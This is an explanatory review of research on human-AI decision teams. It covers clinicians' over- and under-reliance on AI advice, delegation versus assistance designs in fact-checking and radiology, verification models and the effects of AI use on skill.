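Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A team's overall accuracy can't separate the two. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) separates them in seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis or rating, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The paper counts how often each combination of right or wrong first answer, AI answer and final answer occurred.

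The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts. Correct advice counts as rejected if a clinician who was wrong at first stayed wrong. Wrong advice counts as accepted if a clinician who was right at first ended up wrong.

| Study | Clinician | AI | Team | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
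| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

The team beat both the clinicians and the AI in three studies. It failed to do so in the other four, where the AI was clearly better than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues attribute this failure to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes. But their own counts suggest that the teams would have done better if clinicians had overridden the AI less often. In all four studies, clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overrode it. In the knee study, they were wrong 238 times and right 202 times.

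Clinicians rejected correct advice far less often in the spinal and colorectal studies, which used real AI systems, than in the five studies with simulated AI. Two studies are too few to establish why, but simulated errors and successes may not resemble the ones clinicians have learned to expect from a real tool.

The counts also include new answers, which delegation cannot produce. In the colitis study, clinicians corrected 52 answers that they and the AI had both got wrong, and changed 15 that both had got right to wrong ones. This net gain of 37 was more than half of the team's total gain of 70 over the clinicians alone. In the colorectal study, new answers accounted for a net 72 of the total gain of 359. Some of these corrections may have come from looking at the case again, which a clinician could also do without an AI.

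Over-reliance can be much worse than in these seven studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-workers in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that appeared to come from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The drop may not match what would happen with a real product, because the suggestions didn't actually come from an AI and so many of the later ones were wrong.

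An AI may also weaken people's independent judgment over time. A radiologist who relies on one for years, for example, gets less practice. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* cites a field experiment in which students did better with GPT-4 but, after losing access, did worse than students who had never had it. A tutoring version with guidance from teachers largely prevented this harm.

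A drop in unaided performance can make a collaboration look more successful. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* gives an example in which unaided performance falls from 80 to 70 while assisted performance falls from 90 to 85. The benefit of assistance appears to grow from 10 to 15 points, although both results are worse.

People do not always adopt what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Researchers trained a program to distinguish notes by specialists who had the chatbot's help from notes by specialists who did not, and it did little better than chance. This test can detect a general shift in how physicians write and decide, but it could easily miss a few cases where someone followed bad advice.

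### Helping people use advice well

Whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own affects which mistake they make. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Asking for an independent answer first should reduce over-reliance, but people may then cling to that answer. In Campagner and colleagues' seven studies, clinicians always answered first, and in five of the studies they rejected most of the correct advice they received when their first answer was wrong. A hospital that worries more about clinicians rejecting good advice than accepting bad advice might reasonably show the AI's answer first.

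Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* cites experiments in which explanations led people to accept more recommendations but did not help them tell good ones from bad. Interfaces that required people to think before accepting an answer reduced over-reliance but took more effort to use.

Warnings about particular answers may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. Some physicians also saw a general reminder of the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage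 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

The trial does not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the ratings. The ratings may also have been unusually good, because other models can easily detect an error that a researcher has planted. Ratings would help less with mistakes that models from different companies share, as models often did in Spiro's study of forecasts.

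Instead of changing how people see the advice, a developer can change the advice. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people keep their own answer when they feel confident and otherwise follow the AI with some probability. That probability depends on trust, which they model as the share of confident cases on which the AI agrees with the person. If the AI disagrees on a share $D$ of those cases, the error rate on the cases where the person is unsure is

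$$(1-D)\,e_A+D\,e_H,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_H$ are the AI's and the human's error rates on them.

Suppose the human is wrong on half of the unsure cases, the AI is wrong on 20% of them, and the AI disagrees with the human on 30% of the confident cases. The team is then wrong on $0.7\times20\%+0.3\times50\%=29\%$ of the unsure cases. Now suppose a new model is wrong on only 10% of the unsure cases but disagrees with the human on 60% of the confident ones. The team's error rate on the unsure cases rises to $0.4\times10\%+0.6\times50\%=34\%$ because the human listens to the AI less, even though its advice on those cases has improved.

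Amin and colleagues avoid this trade-off by training two models. One imitates people's answers where they tend to be confident, and the other aims for accuracy where people tend to be unsure. A routing rule decides which model's answer the person sees. Team accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a standard AI and 6% higher than with a single model designed for the team. The researchers calculated these gains by applying their model of behaviour to real data on people's accuracy and confidence, without testing the advice on people. The gains therefore depend on the assumption that people trust an AI more when it agrees with them.

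Hemmer and colleagues' image experiment offers some support for that assumption, because participants left more of the complementary model's mistakes uncorrected, and that model made more mistakes on images they could classify themselves. But those mistakes were also on different images, which may have been harder to recognise even with the answer in view.

The method has a drawback that this model of behaviour leaves out. When the AI agrees with a confident user's mistake, a real user may take the agreement as confirmation and stop checking. In the model, this agreement is harmless because confident people ignore the AI anyway. Confident mistakes are also common, as the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues showed. A radiologist who learned that the system sometimes agrees to keep their trust would have good reason to stop trusting it.

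## Direct comparisons and designs that use both

A few studies test delegation and joint adjustment on the same task, or use one after the other. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did both at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where people or an AI judged whether sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

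The AI fact-checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave a verdict with reasons. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and used the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences.

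In the first round, 475 people checked the sentences without the AI. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote. Both figures are below the AI's score.

### Sending uncertain sentences to people

The researchers then let the AI decide every sentence on which its confidence was above 62%, and used the human majority vote for the other 280. On those 280 sentences, the vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. As a share of all the sentences, using the vote there added

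$$\frac{280\times(0.713-0.605)}{1918}\approx0.016.$$

That is about 30 more correct answers, raising accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The whole gain came from choosing the better answer, because the people who voted had not seen the AI's work. The researchers picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

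In joint adjustment without this routing, people rated all the sentences with the AI's help. They did better than people without that help but worse than the AI alone. The AI was confident about most sentences and rarely wrong on those, so people had little to correct there and many chances to introduce mistakes.

Using delegation and joint adjustment in sequence worked best. In a later round, people who rated the uncertain sentences could see the AI's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of those 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

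The quotations probably explain only part of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%. The later round was open to everyone who had taken part before, which means many of the participants had more practice. An earlier test gives a fairer comparison, because ten separate groups rated the uncertain sentences at the same time. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output.

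### Help that misleads

The table shows how often individual people were right in three of the ten groups. The last figure in each row can be calculated from the other two.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

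Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues also found over-reliance when people saw the verdict with a confidence score but no reasons. The verdict alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Paying people a bonus for accuracy did not remove the over-reliance.

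One group saw two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than without help. Perhaps this was because they had twice as much to read as any other group and ignored much of it.

Only the quotations clearly raised overall accuracy, by 6 points. About 4.8 of those points came from sentences the AI had judged correctly. On these, the quotations led more people to the AI's verdict without showing it to them, which counts as choosing the better answer. The remaining point or so came from sentences the AI had judged incorrectly, and it could be due to chance. Only this part of the gain can include new answers, because a new answer must correct a mistake that the person and the AI share.

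Bondi and colleagues' experiment with wildlife photographs supports the same conclusion. People judged deferred photographs more accurately when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. Knowing that a photograph is difficult may lead someone to look longer and avoid a mistake that they and the AI would both have made. We can't tell from average accuracy how often this happened, or how often people reached the same answer as the AI.

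### What practice changed

In a third round of the DeepMind study, the people were more experienced. Working alone, they averaged 82.7% accuracy, compared with 75.1% in the first round. The table gives the team's accuracy over all 1,918 sentences when a majority vote decided the uncertain 280.

| Help shown in the third round | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
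| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Delegation still beat the AI alone, but the quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing people everything reduced their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tested an assistant on beginners could therefore give its experienced staff a tool that makes them less accurate.

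### When to automate, delegate or assist

A hospital could assign a case to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who also sees the AI's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) collected data on all three options. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists served as the correct answer for each patient.

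The AI, an image model published in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than a patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AI scored 0.85, and a formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's probability estimate scored 0.88. The radiologists' judgments therefore contained information missing from the AI's prediction.

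Showing radiologists the AI's predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. They became more accurate when the AI's prediction was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent although both drew on the same X-ray, an error called correlation neglect. The first mistake alone would only waste some of the AI's information, but correlation neglect can make radiologists perform worse with AI assistance than without it.

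The researchers then calculated which option would be best for each level of the AI's prediction, accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. Most patients would go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. When the system assigns a patient to the AI or a radiologist alone, it can gain only by choosing the better answer. Many more patients would go to radiologists with AI help if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment. Nobody ran this system in a clinic, so the result assumes that radiologists would read delegated cases as they read the cases in the experiment.

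*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested such a design on new decisions. Participants judged whether statements were true, with a link to a web search and, in some conditions, OpenAI's GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true. Everyone saw this probability in the first stage, which let the researchers estimate $V(x)$, how often people are right when the AI gives a statement probability $x$ of being true.

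If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, automation is right with probability $\max(x,1-x)$. The AI should therefore decide the statement when

$$V(x)<\max(x,1-x).$$

Suppose people who see an AI probability of 95% are right 88% of the time. Following the AI would be more accurate, so the team should automate these statements. If people who see 60% are right 74% of the time, the team should give those statements to people. Whether to show the probability depends on the shape of the curve $V$. If it bends upwards throughout, showing exact probabilities is at least as good as blurring or hiding them. It would bend downwards in places if, for example, a confident prediction made people stop looking for evidence.

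The curve did bend upwards, and people did worse than automation when the AI was confident. In the second stage, each participant judged eight statements under each of five policies. The most accurate policy automated the confident cases and gave people the rest along with the AI's probability. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy that automated the same kind of cases but didn't show people the probability for the rest, so nearly all the benefit came from delegation.

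The ranking was different when people had to make every decision. Showing them the AI's probability then clearly worked better than showing nothing, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure. An organization that cannot legally automate any decisions therefore has more to gain from assistance than one that can automate the easy cases.

Predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy for all five policies. They assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which other cases the AI has decided. They also assume that $V$ stays the same, so the DeepMind results on practice suggest that an organization would need to re-estimate $V$ as its staff improve.

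The two fact-checking studies gave people different kinds of help, so their findings on whether help is useful after delegation need not conflict. A probability near 50% adds little to what a person already thinks, while a quotation can settle the question even if the AI has misread it. It seems more useful to show people what the AI has found than how uncertain it is.

Participants in the second study saw the AI's probability before giving any answer of their own, so it's impossible to tell from their decisions how often help led to a new answer. But any net benefit of help after delegation was too small to detect, so a large collaborative effect is unlikely.

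Better models also leave less for people to do. Using the estimated $V$, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still give people a substantial share of statements, although a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The same caution applies to the DeepMind result, because that AI was built on a model from 2024.

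### Mammograms that an AI sorts and marks

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* summarizes the MASAI trial, a large test of a combined design in breast screening clinics. An AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it also helped them detect cancers. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

The first safety analysis, from 2023, found a similar rate of cancer detection with 44.3% less reading. The 2026 follow-up found that the AI-supported workflow caught a higher share of cancers without more false alarms. On interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, it was not worse than the old workflow by more than the margin set for the trial.

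This trial is stronger evidence than a simulation on old records, because the radiologists knew about the AI and worked with it on current patients. The reduction in work came largely from sorting, since many mammograms were read once instead of twice. But the trial compares two complete workflows, so the extra cancers could have been found because of the AI's support during reading, because the right women got a second reading, or both.

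The trial therefore can't show whether the gain came from better choices or new answers, because we don't know what the radiologist and the AI would each have concluded alone about the same women. Without results for the AI alone, the trial also doesn't establish complementary team performance, though a screening programme choosing between the two workflows may not need to know that.

### Asking a second person instead of showing advice

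An AI can also influence a decision without anyone seeing its answer. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues call this "displacement" in *Five Degrees of Separation*. A clinician makes a diagnosis, and if the AI agrees, that diagnosis stands. If it disagrees, a second clinician diagnoses the case without knowing about either answer, and the second diagnosis is final.

The researchers compared this with ordinary advice in four medical studies. Some clinicians saw the AI's answer with the case, and others saw it only after giving a first answer.

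| Who decides | Knee scans | Heart traces | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Clinician, with advice from the start | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Clinician, with advice after a first answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician if the AI disagrees | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Asking a second clinician gave the highest accuracy in three of the four studies. In the study of heart traces, it did worse than the AI alone. A short calculation explains the difference. Let $H$ be the accuracy of each clinician and $A$ that of the AI, and suppose there are two possible diagnoses and all errors are independent. The formula that Cabitza and colleagues give for the accuracy of this procedure then simplifies to

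$$D=H+H(1-H)(2A-1).$$

The procedure beats a single clinician whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Beating the AI is harder. The final answer differs from the AI's only when two clinicians both disagree with it, and overruling the AI pays off only if two agreeing clinicians are more reliable than the AI:

$$A<\frac{H^2}{H^2+(1-H)^2}.$$

If clinicians are right 76% of the time, the procedure helps as long as the AI's accuracy is no higher than 91%. If they are right 54% of the time, that limit falls to 58%, below the 70% accuracy of the AI in the heart study.

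When there are only two possible diagnoses, as with the normal and abnormal knee scans, this procedure cannot produce an answer that neither the first clinician nor the AI gave. The second clinician decides only when those two disagree, and must then side with one of them. The gain of 7 points over the AI in the knee study therefore came entirely from choosing the better of the two answers. In tasks with more diagnoses, the second clinician could name a third one, but the published percentages do not show how often this happened.

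The advantage over advice is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers simulated the second-clinician procedure by drawing pairs of recorded answers rather than running it with real teams. Their margins of error for it shrink as they draw more pairs, so these margins don't show how much the result would vary with other clinicians or cases. Only 14 radiologists took part in the knee study and 16 in the spinal study. Both studies' results also appear to come from the data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, so they don't independently support that paper's findings.

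In the endoscopy study, the formula predicted 89% and the simulation gave 85%. One likely reason for the gap is that the clinicians and the AI tended to err on the same cases, which makes a second opinion less useful. Part of the procedure's benefit may also come from using two clinicians on some cases, rather than from the AI, since the other designs use only one.

The first two columns also compare timing directly. Clinicians who saw the AI's advice from the start did 7 points better with knee scans and 16 points better with heart traces than those who had to commit to an answer first. Committing first seems to have made clinicians hold on to their own mistakes. Those who saw the advice from the start gave no separate first answer, so nobody can tell how many of their correct diagnoses were new.

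### Advisers, coaches and delegates in a negotiation

The comparisons so far concern questions with a correct answer. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared forms of help in a trading game, where the result also depends on what other people do. They analysed data from 243 participants in 81 groups of three. Players exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides.

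Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, the model recommended a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. Both are forms of joint adjustment. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help, so delegation was voluntary.

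The table compares the groups' gains with those of groups without AI in an earlier experiment, in percentage points of the largest possible gain. It also gives the number of accepted trades and their average combined value to the two traders, split by whether the proposer had used the AI.

| Help available | Change in group's gain | Preferred by | Trades proposed with AI | Trades proposed without AI |
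|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 44% | 158, worth 3.20 each | 157, worth 2.68 each |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% | 157, worth 2.90 each | 200, worth 2.75 each |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% | 160, worth 3.29 each | 186, worth 3.11 each |

Participants liked the adviser best, but only the delegate was associated with a sizeable gain. That gain, which the abstract calls significant, was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. The correction raised the probability of a result this large by chance from 3% to 10%. The groups without AI also came from a separate experiment, although the rules and pay were the same.

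Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". They argue that people changed or ignored the adviser's good proposals and fell back on cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip, while the delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged. The table only partly supports this. Trades proposed with the adviser were nearly as numerous and as valuable as those proposed by the delegate. Multiplying the number of trades by their value shows that almost nine tenths of the difference between these two games came from trades people proposed without AI.

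The researchers suggest that the delegate's offers improved the whole market, so that players who acted for themselves also found better trades. People may also have delegated the turns they found difficult and kept the ones where a good trade was obvious. Time pressure could have contributed too, since each proposal had a 60-second limit and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond, which left people less time to study the advice.

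No one can tell whether the delegate's gain came from choosing better moves or from new ones, because the game has no correct answer for each turn and nobody recorded what the player and the AI would each have done in the same position. The limit on delegation also depends on being able to score each case separately, but in this game every trade changed what the other players could do next.

### Human working time

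Delegation saved a lot of work in the DeepMind study because people had to rate only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 15%. Those sentences took longer than average to rate, and every form of help slowed people down further. People rated about 25 sentences an hour in the first round, and about 15 of the less certain sentences an hour with quotations. At those rates, rating every sentence once without help would take about 76 hours, and rating the 280 once with quotations would take about 19.

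The gain still required a lot of work. A majority vote needs several ratings per sentence, and with five or six, rating the 280 sentences would take roughly 95 to 115 hours. This would yield about 67 more correct answers than the AI alone, at about an hour and a half of work for each. That may be reasonable for a test set that a company will use many times, but not for checking everyday chatbot answers.

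Joint adjustment rarely saves time by itself. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took about 4% longer when they could see the AI's predictions. Cabitza and colleagues count two judgments per case when someone answers both before and after seeing the advice. Their second-clinician procedure needs a further judgment only when the AI disagrees, so it required between 1.26 and 1.39 judgments per case in the four studies. The researchers did not measure time, and confirming a first answer may take only a few seconds.

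People can also let the AI do the work and then check it, which takes less time than a full second reading. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this as a choice that workers make for themselves. Let $p_H$ and $p_A$ be the accuracy of the human and the AI, and let $\phi$ be the share of the AI's errors that the worker finds when checking. If the worker redoes every case in which they find an error, the share of correct results is

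$$p_A+(1-p_A)\,\phi\,p_H.$$

Suppose a worker alone is right 75% of the time and needs five minutes per case. The AI is right 65% of the time, and checking its answer takes two minutes.

| How the work is done | Correct results | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 75% | 5.0 |
| AI, checked by someone who finds 80% of its errors | 86% | 3.4 |
| AI, checked by someone who finds 20% of its errors | 70% | 2.35 |

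A good checker is faster and more accurate with the AI than without it. A poor checker is even faster, but makes more mistakes than without the AI. The final answer is always either the AI's or the checker's own, so the good checker's gain comes from choosing between them. The model assumes that checkers never reject a correct answer, so it leaves out the losses that occur when real checkers do.

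Huang and colleagues point out that the worker and the institution may want different things, because the worker spends the time while the institution bears much of the harm from errors. A worker can therefore have good reason to delegate and check little, even when this makes the institution worse off. In the model, the worker's benefit rises or falls in proportion to the share of cases they delegate, so they do best by delegating either everything or nothing. As a result, two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to check can make opposite choices, with one delegating every case and the other none.

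### Effects on skill

With delegation, people lose practice on the kinds of cases that go to the AI. Joint adjustment keeps people involved in every case, but they may stop forming judgments of their own. Neither the fact-checking studies nor the medical ones followed people long enough to compare these effects.

The DeepMind study shows that people can improve while an AI handles part of the work, but not which arrangement teaches them most. The participants had rated sentences with different kinds of help or with none, and some had also worked on similar tasks for other teams. They might have improved faster or slower without AI.

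Cabitza and colleagues rate each design for its risk of eroding skills. They rate full automation as the riskiest and see less risk when clinicians must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. For the spinal X-rays, they would prefer to have clinicians answer first because of the lower risk to skills, since this design was only one point less accurate than asking a second clinician. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and none of the four studies measured a loss of skill.

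*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* adds that delegation can build one skill while weakening another. A radiologist who reads fewer scans may get worse at reading them but better at supervising an AI. A hospital can change its workflow in a day, but a radiologist needs time to regain a lost skill. The paper also simulates work with several specialized stages and too few people to review them all, where each review improves the abilities of the people and the AI involved. Assigning reviews based on how those abilities had developed produced more than the best fixed schedule, and a simple priority rule kept almost all of this gain.

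Deferral rules normally leave out this benefit of practice, because they assign cases based only on who is more likely to be right today. A hospital could set aside some routine scans for radiologists to read without the AI, though this would slightly reduce accuracy or take a little more time. To find out whether this is worthwhile, it would have to assign radiologists to different workflows at random and test their unaided reading over several years. Taking the AI away from one group for a day would show how well those radiologists read without it now, but not how well they would read if they had never used it.
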